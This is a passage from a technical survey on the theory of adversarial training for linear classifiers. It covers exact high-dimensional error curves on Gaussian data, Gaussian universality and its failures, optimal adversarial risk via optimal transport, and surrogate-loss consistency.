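VC and Rademacher bounds describe how the required sample size grows, but their constants are too loose to determine whether a slightly stronger training attack helps or hurts. Starting in 2020, several groups returned to Gaussian data and linear classifiers to answer such questions exactly.

### The proportional regime

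In the proportional regime, the number of examples $n$ and the dimension $d$ grow together while $n/d$ stays fixed. The learner always has the same number of examples per weight, so its estimation error persists. If $d$ were fixed while $n$ grew, that error would vanish for any sensible method. The quantities that determine the risk are sums over many coordinates, so their random fluctuations vanish and the error settles at a definite number for each value of $n/d$.

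The average of $y_i x_i$ gives the simplest example. Suppose the noise has variance one in each coordinate and the mean $\mu$ has length $V$. The average equals $\mu$ plus noise of variance $1/n$ per coordinate, so $w\cdot\mu$ is close to $V^2$ and $\|w\|_2^2$ is close to $V^2 + d/n$. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, the adversarial accuracy is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{V^2}{\sqrt{V^2 + d/n}} - \varepsilon\right).$$

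The formula has no unknown constant. For $V = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, it gives an accuracy of 76.0% when $n = d$, 81.4% when $n = 4d$, and 84.1% with unlimited data.

In this setting, the ratio of mean to noise stays fixed as the dimension $d$ increases, and a learner needs a number of examples proportional to $d$ to get near the best accuracy. In the setting that Schmidt and colleagues studied, the mean grows relative to the noise, so one example is enough for ordinary learning and roughly $\sqrt d$ examples are enough for robust learning.

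### Reducing adversarial training to a few equations

Logistic and hinge losses give no closed formula for the trained weights, but Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found the limiting accuracy with a method they and Hassani had earlier applied to linear regression. The method has four steps, shown here for noise of variance one.

The first step rewrites the training problem. By the dual-norm identity, the loss on example $i$ is $\ell(y_i\,w\cdot x_i - \varepsilon\|w\|_*)$. Each vector $y_i x_i$ equals $\mu$ plus Gaussian noise, and these noise vectors form the rows of an $n\times d$ matrix $Z$. Let $v_i$ stand for the margin of example $i$, and let a multiplier $u_i$ enforce this. The problem becomes

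$$\min_{w,v}\ \max_u\ \frac1n\Big[\Big(\sum_i u_i\Big)\mu\cdot w + u^\top Z w - u^\top v\Big] + \frac1n\sum_i \ell\big(v_i - \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

This has one more maximisation than before, but the random matrix now appears only in the term $u^\top Z w$.

The second step applies the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which replaces that term with

$$\|w\|_2\; g\cdot u + \|u\|_2\; h\cdot w,$$

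where $g$ and $h$ are vectors of $n$ and $d$ independent standard normal variables. The new problem has $n + d$ random numbers instead of $nd$. The theorem builds on an inequality that Gordon proved in 1988, and it guarantees that the two problems have the same limiting value.

In the third step, three features of $w$ stay fixed while the rest of the problem is solved: the component $\theta$ along $\mu$, the length $\alpha$ of the remainder, and the dual norm $\gamma = \|w\|_*$. The sums over $g$ and $h$ converge to averages, and the loss enters through its Moreau envelope,

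$$e_\ell(x;\tau) = \min_t\left[\frac{(x-t)^2}{2\tau} + \ell(t)\right].$$

The envelope reflects how training has already moved the margins of the training examples towards lower loss. The remaining optimisation is over six numbers, or seven if the classifier can fit the whole sample under attack, and simple gradient methods solve it quickly.

The last step inserts the solution into the Gaussian risk formula. The standard and adversarial accuracies are

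$$\Phi\left(\frac{V\theta}{\sqrt{\theta^2+\alpha^2}}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Phi\left(\frac{V\theta - \varepsilon\gamma}{\sqrt{\theta^2+\alpha^2}}\right).$$

Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) derived similar formulas at about the same time in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*. They also covered a model in which a linear rule generates the labels from Gaussian inputs. Both groups had to handle a norm of $w$ inside the loss, whereas in ordinary regularised training any such norm is outside it. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks the answer depends on how $\mu$ is spread over the coordinates, so the problem can't be simply rotated to put $\mu$ along one axis.

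The limits are accurate at modest sizes. In 400 dimensions, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found a near-perfect match between the formulas and gradient descent averaged over 100 trials. The simulated data were also Gaussian, so the match confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the formulas hold for other data.

### How accuracy changes with the attack and the sample

The curves have two parts, separated by a threshold in $n/d$. Below the threshold, some linear classifier classifies every training example correctly even under attack, and above it none does. For $V = 1$, the formula of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi gives a threshold of $n/d = 3.70$ without an attack and $1.51$ under an $\ell_2$ attack with $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

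Below the threshold, gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin under attack. An $\ell_2$ attack reduces the margin of every unit-norm classifier by $\varepsilon$, so the classifier with the largest ordinary margin also has the largest margin under attack. Adversarial training therefore returns the same classifier, with the same standard accuracy, for every $\varepsilon$ in this range.

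Above the threshold, adversarial training against $\ell_2$ attacks raises standard accuracy. With the logistic loss, this happens because the trained weights shrink as $\varepsilon$ grows, and for very small weights the loss is almost linear in the margin. Minimising a linear loss gives weights in the direction of the average of $y_i x_i$, which is a better estimate of $\mu$ than the largest-margin classifier. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches the length of that average, $\sqrt{V^2 + d/n}$, the weights are exactly zero and no longer define a classifier. The table gives the two ends of the curve for $V = 1$.

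| $n/d$ | Largest $\varepsilon$ at which the sample is separable | Standard accuracy up to that $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ at which the weights vanish | Standard accuracy just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 68.0% | 1.73 | 71.8% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 70.2% | 1.41 | 76.0% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 71.8% | 1.22 | 79.3% |

The best attack size for training can therefore differ from the one expected at test time. For $\ell_2$ attacks and spherical noise, the adversarial accuracy is $\Phi(Vc - \varepsilon)$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the test attack. The training attack that gives the largest $c$ is best for every test attack, so adversarial training acts here as a regulariser. With $n = d$, $V = 1$ and a test attack of size 0.5, training with an attack of size 0.5 gives an adversarial accuracy of 51%, while training with one just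 below 1.41 gives 58%.

Taheri and colleagues found something similar for the hinge loss under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The best training $\varepsilon$ was typically larger than the test $\varepsilon$, and it fell as the sample size grew.

Standard accuracy follows a different curve under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. It falls with $\varepsilon$ while the sample is separable, then rises, then falls again after a point that depends on $n/d$. An $\ell_1$ attack produces the same sequence. Experiments at only a few values of $\varepsilon$ could therefore show that adversarial training helps standard accuracy or that it hurts, depending on where those values fall on the curve. The soft-thresholding calculation for a known mean explains only the final fall, where the estimate of $\mu$ is already good and increasing $\varepsilon$ mainly discards useful features.

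More data helped in all these experiments. Some models show double descent, in which the error peaks near the point where the model can just fit the sample. The earlier regression work had found this for squared loss, but neither group saw it for classification with decreasing losses.

### Regularisation and attacks that leave the label unchanged

Awasthi and colleagues recommended regularising with the dual norm of the attack because it removes the dimension factor from their Rademacher bound, but a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) tested the advice by computing the errors directly. The inputs are spherical Gaussian vectors, and a hidden weight vector $w_\star$ determines the labels, possibly with noise. The limiting errors depend on three numbers: the overlap of $w$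 with $w_\star$, the length of $w$, and its dual norm.

Regularising with the dual norm significantly improved both robustness and accuracy compared with other norms. The choice of norm mattered more as the attack grew stronger, particularly when data were scarce. These results support the recommendation to use the dual norm with exact errors instead of bounds, but they assume a specific data distribution.

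Their formulas also separate standard error from boundary error. If the length and dual norm of $w$ stay fixed, turning $w$ towards $w_\star$ lowers the standard error but raises the boundary error, because more inputs near the boundary are classified correctly without the attack and can be misclassified under it. The total adversarial error still falls.

Some of these errors come from attacks that change the true answer. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study attacks that leave the true score $w_\star\cdot x$ exactly as it was, which they call consistent. Such a perturbation must be orthogonal to $w_\star$. It can move the classifier's score only through the part of $w$ that points away from $w_\star$, so a consistent attack exists at $x$ exactly when

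$$\varepsilon\,\min_{\nu}\|w - \nu w_\star\|_* \;\ge\; |w\cdot x| .$$

For $\ell_2$ attacks and Gaussian inputs with variance one, the probability of this is $2\Phi(\varepsilon\sqrt{1-c^2}) - 1$, where $c$ is now the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $w_\star$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, an unrestricted adversary can change the prediction on 68% of inputs. A consistent adversary can do so on 34% if $c = 0.9$ and on 11% if $c = 0.99$.

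When the labels have no noise, the error under consistent attacks equals the ordinary adversarial error at a smaller $\varepsilon$. For $\ell_2$ attacks, $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. A classifier that has learned $w_\star$ perfectly makes no errors under consistent attacks, but its ordinary adversarial risk is still positive. The consistent-attack definition is close to the exact-in-the-ball definition but counts fewer attacks, because a perturbation can change the true score without changing the true label.

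The same paper considers a model in which the classifier receives features computed from hidden variables, so the number of features can exceed what the data require. Adding features often improved robustness overall but made the classifier more vulnerable on some inputs, so the effect of overparameterisation depends on which adversarial error one measures. These trends could reverse when the number of features became extreme.

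### Training dynamics and in-context learning

The formulas so far describe the end of training. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyzes stochastic gradient descent during training. Each step draws a fresh example from a two-class Gaussian mixture, finds the worst $\ell_2$ perturbation exactly, and updates the weights. As $d$ grows, with the number of steps proportional to $d$, the adversarial risk follows a deterministic curve given by a system of differential equations.

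For least squares with one Gaussian class, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser of the adversarial risk. A small enough constant rate does guarantee it in ordinary least squares without label noise, because every example has zero residual at the solution and the random gradients shrink to zero as training approaches it. Under attack, each example still has a positive loss at the solution, and its gradient keeps moving the weights away.

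Sabelli also shows that adversarial training behaves, up to constant factors in the risk, like ordinary least squares with a learning rate and ridge penalty that change during training. If the process converges, its limit solves a ridge regression problem whose penalty is determined by a fixed-point equation. Ribeiro and colleagues had found this resemblance to ridge regression in the training objective, and Sabelli shows it in the path of the algorithm as well.

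Choosing the learning rate that lowers the risk most at the next step is short-sighted. The Polyak step size is instead chosen to give the largest decrease in distance to the solution. The two choices differ mainly when the noise variance differs across directions or when the current effective ridge penalty doesn't match the one at the solution.

A result from October 2026 moves from one Gaussian problem to a whole family of them. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* considers tasks that share the same means and covariance up to a random rotation. For $\ell_2$ attacks smaller than $\|\mu\|_2$, the best robust weights for a task are

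$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \tau\,\|(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu\|_2 = \varepsilon ,$$

which is another form of the earlier solution $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z)$. A linear transformer that sees $N$ unperturbed examples of a new task in its prompt can come within order $1/N$ of the lowest adversarial risk.

The transformer needs one layer for each distinct noise variance among the directions in which $\mu$ has a component, because each layer lets it multiply by the covariance once more and the inverse above is a polynomial in $\Sigma$ applied to $\mu$. With spherical noise, one layer is enough. Adversarial pretraining finds suitable parameters, but standard pretraining doesn't, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The constants may depend on the dimension, so the theorem covers the case of many examples at fixed $d$ and gives no exact curve for the proportional regime.

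### Overfitting noisy labels without Gaussian data

Chen, Cao and Gu (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, drop the Gaussian assumption and prove an upper bound instead of an exact curve. Each input is $y\mu$ plus noise with independent sub-Gaussian coordinates, meaning that large values are about as rare as for a normal variable, or rarer. A small fraction $\eta$ of the labels may be wrong. Adversarial training runs gradient descent on the exponential loss until the classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones.

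Overfitting is benign when a classifier memorises such errors and still predicts well. For $\ell_p$ attacks with $1 \le p \le 2$, Chen, Cao and Gu bound the limiting adversarial risk by

$$\eta + \exp\left(-C_1\left(\frac{\|\mu\|_2^2 - 4\varepsilon\|\mu\|_*}{(C_2+\varepsilon)\sqrt d} - \varepsilon\right)^2\right).$$

If the length of $\mu$ grows faster than $d^{1/4}$ but no faster than $\sqrt d$, the second term vanishes as $d$ grows, and the risk approaches the noise level $\eta$. For $p > 2$ the attack can do more damage at the same $\varepsilon$, so the theorem requires a smaller $\varepsilon$.

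This is possible because independent noise vectors are almost orthogonal in very high dimension, so the classifier can memorise a wrong label using a direction almost orthogonal to a fresh input. The theorem requires $d$ to be at least of order $n^2\log n$. For 1,000 examples that means millions of features, up to an unspecified constant factor, whereas in the proportional regime 1,000 examples would have perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand features. The attack must also be smaller than the margin of the training data. The theorem proves that robust overfitting can be harmless on non-Gaussian data, but under conditions far from those of the exact curves.

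### Gaussian universality

Extending the error curves themselves beyond Gaussian data takes a different kind of theorem, called a Gaussian universality theorem. It shows that training on some non-Gaussian data gives the same limiting errors as training on Gaussian data with matching means and covariances. The central limit theorem makes this plausible, since a linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of many coordinates. But it doesn't prove universality, because the trained weights depend on the training data. Even with Gaussian inputs, a trained classifier's scores on its training examples are usually not normally distributed.

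Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved a general universality theorem for the lowest training loss. Their proof gradually rotates the original data $X$ into a Gaussian version $G$ along the path $\sin(t)X + \cos(t)G$ and shows that the lowest loss barely changes. The theorem allows nonconvex losses but requires independent examples in the proportional regime, sub-Gaussian projections, and weights $w$ within a "domain of Gaussianity", a set of directions along which the inputs look normal. For inputs with independent coordinates, $w$ meets this last requirement if its length stays bounded and its largest coordinate tends to zero. Under further conditions, the result extends to test error.

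A single Gaussian doesn't have two clusters, so it can't always stand in for data with separate classes. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) gives conditions under which a mixture of Gaussians produces the same errors as one Gaussian, and shows that even a slight correlation between the target weights and the cluster means breaks the equivalence. The equivalence therefore doesn't hold for the two-class Gaussian model, where that correlation is the only signal.

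Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023) therefore match each class separately in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*. They prove that training on a general mixture gives the same limiting training and test errors as training on a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances. They crucially assume that a central limit theorem holds within each class for all permitted weights at once.

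They tested this on clothing images generated by a network trained on Fashion-MNIST. After passing the images through a random layer with 1,176 outputs, they trained logistic and ridge classifiers to separate odd-numbered classes from even ones, and compared the errors with those on a ten-cluster Gaussian mixture. The errors agreed, which supports the theory on data that look nothing like Gaussian noise. However, the network that generated the images took Gaussian inputs, and the experiment had no adversary.

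### Whether universality covers the adversarial loss

Neither Saeed and Montanari nor Dandi and colleagues state their theorems for adversarial training. In their setting, the loss depends on $w$ only through the scores $w\cdot x$, and any penalty on $w$ is a separate term, whereas the adversarial loss $\ell(y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_*)$ also depends on the norm of $w$.

For decreasing losses, we can remove this obstacle by replacing $\|w\|_*$ inside the loss with a number $s$ and allowing only weights with $\|w\|_* \le s$. The loss then depends on the score alone, and the theorem of Saeed and Montanari allows this kind of constraint. Minimising over $s$ as well recovers the adversarial problem, because a value of $s$ above $\|w\|_*$ only raises the loss. For two symmetric classes, $y_i x_i$ can serve as the data vector, so the class labels cause no difficulty. If $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$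 stays bounded and the loss doesn't change too steeply, a finite grid of values of $s$ is enough, and the lowest adversarial training loss is universal under the theorem's other conditions.

Test accuracy under attack also depends on $w\cdot\mu$, $\|w\|_2$ and $\|w\|_*$. Similar constraints can determine these quantities if the Gaussian problem gives them unique values, as Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove it does in their model. Adversarial training must also keep the weights within the domain of Gaussianity, which is harder to verify.

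Taheri and colleagues conjectured that their formulas hold for sub-Gaussian data and supported this with simulations in which each noise coordinate was $+1$ or $-1$. The 2024 study of regularisation norms justifies its use of Gaussian inputs by citing universality theorems. Those theorems concern ordinary training, so they support the choice only indirectly, though the argument above makes relying on them more reasonable for linear classifiers with spread-out weights.

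### Where the Gaussian predictions fail

Universality can fail when a classifier puts most of its weight on a few coordinates. Suppose one feature has mean $1.5y$ and the classifier uses only that feature. If the noise is normal with variance one, the adversarial risk is 11.5% for $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 18.4% for $\varepsilon = 0.6$. If the noise is instead $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, which has the same mean and variance, the risk is zero for $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 50% for $\varepsilon = 0.6$. When the same signal is spread over hundreds of independent features, their sum is almost normal, and both kinds of noise give roughly the Gaussian figures under $\ell_2$ attacks.

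Sparse weights therefore break the Gaussian approximation only when just a handful of features keep any weight, as in the example of Dan and colleagues, where the whole mean lies in one coordinate. Soft-thresholding under $\ell_\infty$ attacks may discard half of the features and still leave thousands that share the weight equally.

Saeed and Montanari give two such failures for ordinary training. In the first, the coordinates are $+1$ or $-1$ and the loss is zero when the score is exactly $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier that uses a single coordinate then has zero loss, which is impossible on Gaussian data with enough examples. The second shows that spreading out the weights isn't always enough. Every input has one non-zero coordinate, equal to $\pm\sqrt d$, and every weight is $\pm1/\sqrt d$. The score is always $+1$ or $-1$, so its average absolute value is 1, compared with about 0.80 for a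 normal variable with the same variance.

Dependence between coordinates can have this effect in more natural data. Suppose one random factor scales all the noise in an input, much as contrast varies between photographs, so that the noise variance is 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability and averages one. For a classifier of length one whose mean margin after the attack is 2.5, the Gaussian formula gives a risk of 0.6%, while the true risk is 1.5%. Adding coordinates doesn't remove this error, because they all share the factor. Heavy-tailed data can also violate the theorems' assumption of sub-Gaussian projections, and if the variance is infinite, no Gaussian distribution can match it.

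Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, give a more general account. They split the trained weights into their average over training samples and a random remainder. The score on a fresh input is then approximately the score under the average weights plus independent Gaussian noise, so it is Gaussian in the limit only if the score under the average weights is. The derivation relies on a conjectured extension of the min-max theorem to non-Gaussian data, so the result is well supported but not yet proved.

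They illustrate the breakdown with linear regression on 50 examples of 30 features, each of which has a two-peaked distribution. With squared loss, Gaussian data with the same means and covariances predict the test error correctly even though the score isn't normally distributed, because the average squared residual depends only on means and covariances. The prediction fails when they mix in some absolute loss, whose average depends on the whole distribution.

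Adversarial training removes this protection for squared loss. With residual $r$, the attacked loss $(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*)^2$ contains the term $2\varepsilon\|w\|_*|r|$, which depends on the absolute residual whenever $\varepsilon$ is positive. Gaussian predictions that work for ordinary least squares may therefore fail for the adversarial version on the same data.

Non-linear classifiers are even harder to analyze. The universality theorems cover random features, where a fixed random layer transforms the input and training fits only the last layer. But an adversary changes the input before that layer, and the resulting changes in the features don't form a norm ball, so the dual-norm formula no longer applies. Taheri and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case attack with a linear approximation, which would describe training against a weaker adversary.

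Even where universality holds, it shows only that one training method has nearly the same error on two kinds of data, not that the two problems are equally hard. A linear classifier with spread-out weights can have nearly the same error on the Bernoulli model as on matching Gaussian data, but rounding undoes the attack only in the Bernoulli model. The exact curves for linear training therefore extend to a broad class of distributions, but other classifiers may do much better on some of them.

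## 2019 to 2026: optimal adversarial risk and surrogate losses for arbitrary distributions

The exact curves for linear training do not show how well the best possible classifier would do on the same data. When two classes are equally likely, the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve has an exact formula for every distribution. Its value depends on the data distribution, as in the Gaussian case, but the proof does not assume a particular form for that distribution. Finding a classifier that achieves this risk, or estimating the risk from a sample, requires further conditions.

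### The lowest adversarial risk as a matching problem

Suppose there are positive examples at 2, 6 and 10 on a line and negative examples at 1, 3 and 7, all equally likely. The adversary can move each by up to $\varepsilon = 0.6$. If a positive and a negative example lie at most $2\varepsilon = 1.2$ apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint. The classifier gives only one answer there, so it errs on at least one of them. Here, 2 conflicts with 1 and 3, and 6 conflicts with 7.

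The pairs (2, 1) and (6, 7) have no example in common, so every classifier makes at least two adversarial errors on the six examples, which is a risk of at least one third. The rule "positive if $x > 4.5$" achieves this minimum because it errs only on the positive example at 2 and the negative one at 7. Without an attack, a classifier with several thresholds could label all six correctly.

The same argument works for any finite set of examples. The largest number of conflicting pairs that share no examples is a lower bound on the number of errors. By König's theorem on matchings, this number equals the smallest number of examples whose removal ends every conflict. A classifier that outputs $+1$ throughout the perturbation sets of the remaining positive examples and $-1$ elsewhere errs only on the removed examples, so it attains the bound.

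For general distributions, a coupling takes the place of the matching. A coupling is a way of pairing all the probability in one class with all the probability in the other. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal proved that

$$\min_f R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f) = \tfrac12(1 - D), \qquad D = \min_{\text{couplings}} \Pr\big[\|x - x'\| > 2\varepsilon\big],$$

where $x$ comes from the positive class and $x'$ from the negative class. In the example, one of the three pairs must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so $D = \tfrac13$ and the formula again gives a risk of one third. With $\varepsilon = 0$, $D$ is the total variation distance between the classes and the formula gives the lowest standard risk.

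*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a shorter proof. It uses Strassen's theorem, by which $D$ is the largest value of $P_+(A) - P_-(A^{2\varepsilon})$ over closed sets $A$, where $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of the two classes and $A^{2\varepsilon}$ contains every point within $2\varepsilon$ of $A$. A classifier that answers $+1$ within $\varepsilon$ of $A$ and $-1$ elsewhere is right on every positive example in $A$, even under attack. The only negative examples it can get wrong are those in $A^{2\varepsilon}$. Its risk is therefore at most $\tfrac12(1 - P_+(A) + P_-(A^{2\varepsilon}))$, which equals $\tfrac12(1-D)$ when $A$ attains the maximum.

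More familiar distances between distributions give weaker bounds. If $W$ is the smallest average distance between paired points, the risk is at least $\tfrac12(1 - W/2\varepsilon)$. In the example $W = 7/3$, so this bound is negative and therefore uninformative. Distant pairs dominate the average in $W$, whereas $D$ counts every pair more than $2\varepsilon$ apart equally.

The identity also means that the lowest adversarial risk equals the highest standard risk the adversary can force by moving the points of each class before seeing the classifier. In the example, moving the points at 1 and 2 to 1.5, and those at 6 and 7 to 6.5, makes every ordinary classifier err at least a third of the time. The fixed shift in the Gaussian model is another such attack.

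On this basis, *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) recommends ordinary training on adversarially altered data instead of adversarial training on normal data. This advice is incomplete, because some classifiers that are optimal on the altered data may not be robust. At 1.5 and 6.5 both labels are equally likely, so an ordinary learner has the same risk whichever label it predicts there. If it predicts $+1$ at 1.5 but $-1$ everywhere else nearby, the adversary can make it misclassify both 1 and 2, whereas the best robust classifier misclassifies only one of them.

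### Bounds for image datasets

The matching is easy to compute for a finite dataset. Bhagoji and co-authors took 2,000 training images from each of two classes: the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They marked every pair of images more than $2\varepsilon$ apart and used a standard assignment algorithm to find the best matching.

Under $\ell_2$ attacks, they compared this bound with the error of adversarially trained networks on the same images. The networks' error exceeded the bound, and the gap widened as $\varepsilon$ grew, especially on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging once $\varepsilon$ passed 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. But the best possible classifier was reduced to guessing at a much larger $\varepsilon$ on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, so overlap between the perturbation sets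 of these images does not explain why training failed on CIFAR-10.

Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the bound was almost always zero until $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where it jumped to one half. An attack of that size can turn every image into the same uniform grey. For the much smaller attacks that researchers usually study, the bound allows a perfect classifier on these images, which agrees with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured.

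Pydi and Jog made similar calculations for all three datasets, SVHN, and augmented versions of the data. They obtained non-zero values, which means that for some attack sizes no classifier could be perfect even on the training images.

A value of zero is much less informative. These bounds apply to the images in the sample, and the best classifier for a sample can fit patterns that occur in it by chance. On average, the value for a sample is therefore no higher than the value for the underlying distribution, and it can be far lower. In the earlier 401-feature Gaussian example, a sample of 50,000 typically gives a bound of zero, although the lowest adversarial risk for the distribution is 21.2%.

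### A counterexample to convex losses

Training minimises a surrogate loss instead of the risk itself. The loss is consistent if every sequence of score functions whose average loss approaches its minimum also has risk approaching its minimum. In ordinary classification, a convex loss is consistent for every distribution exactly when it is differentiable at zero, with a negative slope there. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all satisfy this condition.

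Under adversarial attack, no convex loss is consistent for every distribution. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives a simple counterexample and credits the result to Meunier and co-authors. Both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$, so the input gives no information about the label. The lowest adversarial risk is one half, which a constant classifier achieves.

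Now let the score be 0.01 everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where it is $-0.01$. The adversary can move every positive example to the centre, where the classifier misclassifies it. The classifier misclassifies negative examples even without an attack, except at the centre, which has probability zero. Its adversarial risk is therefore 100%.

The logistic loss is nevertheless almost as low as it can be. The worst margin for every example is $-0.01$, so the adversarial loss is $\ln(1+e^{0.01}) \approx 0.698$. No score function can have a loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, because at every point the two labels are equally likely and, for any convex loss $\ell$ and score $s$,

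$$\tfrac12\big(\ell(s) + \ell(-s)\big) \ge \ell(0).$$

Replacing 0.01 with ever smaller numbers brings the loss as close to the minimum as we like, while the adversarial risk stays at 100%.

Without an adversary, these small scores would do no harm, because positive and negative scores both give an error rate of one half where the two labels are equally likely. But if an adversary can change the classifier's prediction by perturbing an input, it can cause an error whichever label is correct.

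### Conditions that restore consistency

One remedy is to choose a loss that makes scores near zero expensive. According to Frank, an earlier paper by Frank and Niles-Weed proved that a loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution exactly when some score $s$ satisfies

$$\tfrac12\big(\ell(s) + \ell(-s)\big) < \ell(0).$$

The ramp loss from the Rademacher bounds meets this condition. It equals 1 at a margin of zero, but its average over the margins $\gamma$ and $-\gamma$ is one half. When the label is uncertain, committing to an answer therefore gives a lower expected loss than keeping the score near zero. No convex loss meets the condition, so the remedy comes without the guarantee that every local minimum is global.

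The other remedy is to restrict the distribution. If the inputs have a density, losses such as the logistic loss are adversarially consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is unique "up to degeneracy". This means that there can be several best classifiers, but for any two of them, every classifier whose positive region contains the intersection of theirs and lies within their union must also be a best one. The counterexample violates this condition. Always answering $+1$ and always answering $-1$ are both optimal, so every other classifier would have to be optimal too, and most are not.

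Uniqueness holds exactly when some optimal attack produces data with zero probability on inputs where both labels are equally likely. Take two Gaussian classes on a line with the same variance. If $\varepsilon$ is less than half the distance between their means, the optimal attack moves the means closer together, and the labels are equally likely only at the midpoint, so convex losses are consistent. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches half the distance, the attack can merge the classes and consistency fails. In the Gaussian model, the problem therefore appears only when robust classification is impossible.

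Consistency only describes the limit, so for a trained classifier we also want to bound its excess risk in terms of its excess loss. The simplest case is a distribution on which some classifier has zero adversarial risk. Whenever a classifier makes an adversarial error, the adversary can reach a margin of zero or less, where the loss is at least $\ell(0)$. The adversarial risk is therefore at most the adversarial loss divided by $\ell(0)$, which is about 1.44 times the loss for the logistic loss.

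Frank proves a linear bound for noisy labels too, under a bounded-noise condition named after Massart. In the data produced by an optimal attack on the surrogate loss, the probability of the label $+1$ must differ from one half by at least $\alpha$ at almost every input. The excess adversarial risk is then at most

$$\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\ell(0) - C(\tfrac12 - \alpha)}$$

times the excess adversarial loss, where $C(p)$ is the lowest average loss at an input whose label is $+1$ with probability $p$. For the hinge loss this factor is about $1.31/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, an excess loss of 0.01 allows at most 5.2 percentage points of excess risk. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the guarantee is useless, because it exceeds 100%.

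The condition is hard to check because it concerns the attacked data. It holds with $\alpha = 0.25$ when the inputs lie in two intervals at least $2\varepsilon$ apart and the label is $+1$ with probability one quarter in one interval and three quarters in the other. But clear labels before the attack do not guarantee the condition, because an attack can mix inputs that each had a clear label. Which conditions on the original data suffice is an open question.

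For distributions that satisfy uniqueness but not bounded noise, Frank gives a weaker bound that depends on how much of the attacked data has nearly even odds of either label. In the Gaussian example, this bound gets weaker as $\varepsilon$ approaches half the distance between the means. All these bounds compare a classifier with the best classifier of any form. They apply to the expected loss, so they do not cover errors from a finite sample or imperfect optimisation.

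### The best robust linear classifier without Gaussian data

If the classifier must be linear, there is a way to approach the best adversarial risk for a wide range of distributions. Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, scales the weights so that their dual norm is 1. A classifier then makes an adversarial error exactly when its margin is at most $\varepsilon$. The method replaces this abrupt step with a smooth one, and minimises

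$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Q\left(\frac{y_i\,w\cdot x_i - \varepsilon}{h}\right),$$

where $Q$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0, such as the upper tail of a normal distribution. The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the step and shrinks as the sample grows. With a suitable bandwidth, the excess adversarial risk is at most of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ for every attack size at once.

The theorem needs a "small-ball" condition, which prevents the margins of any linear classifier from concentrating around a single value. If many margins lay very close to $\varepsilon$, the smooth step could miscount the errors. The condition holds whenever the inputs in each class have a density. It fails for the Bernoulli model, where a classifier that uses one coordinate has only two possible margins. It also fails for images with a pixel that is always black, because a classifier that uses only that pixel has margin zero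 on every image.

Smoothing makes this condition necessary. RERM learns half-spaces without it, but the error count that RERM minimises has no useful gradient. The smoothed objective has a useful gradient but is not convex, and the optimiser is guaranteed to find only a stationary point. A narrower step approximates the error count better but makes the objective less smooth.

In experiments with 20 features and up to 10,000 examples, the risk approached the optimum, and every stationary point found was a global minimum. One set of experiments used Gaussian inputs, and another replaced their negative values with zero. This replacement violates the small-ball condition because it makes each feature exactly zero for a large share of the inputs. The method may therefore work more widely than the theorem guarantees. In a separate two-dimensional test with unequal variances, keeping the bandwidth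 fixed at 1 prevented the method from reaching the optimum.

Dohmatob compares the method with an earlier one by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri that is not limited to linear classifiers. The earlier method removes the fewest examples needed to leave those with different labels well separated, then classifies by nearest neighbours. It is consistent but has no guaranteed rate. Dohmatob considers the removal step computationally infeasible, but for two classes it is the matching problem above, which has efficient algorithms.

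### Regression with an unknown smooth function

When the target can be any smooth function, its smoothness determines how much an attack matters. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, consider outputs equal to $f(x)$ plus noise, where $f$ is unknown. The adversary can move a new input by up to $r$, and the error is the largest difference between the estimate at the altered input and $f$ at the original one. For the average absolute error, the best achievable worst-case rate is

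$$r^{\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

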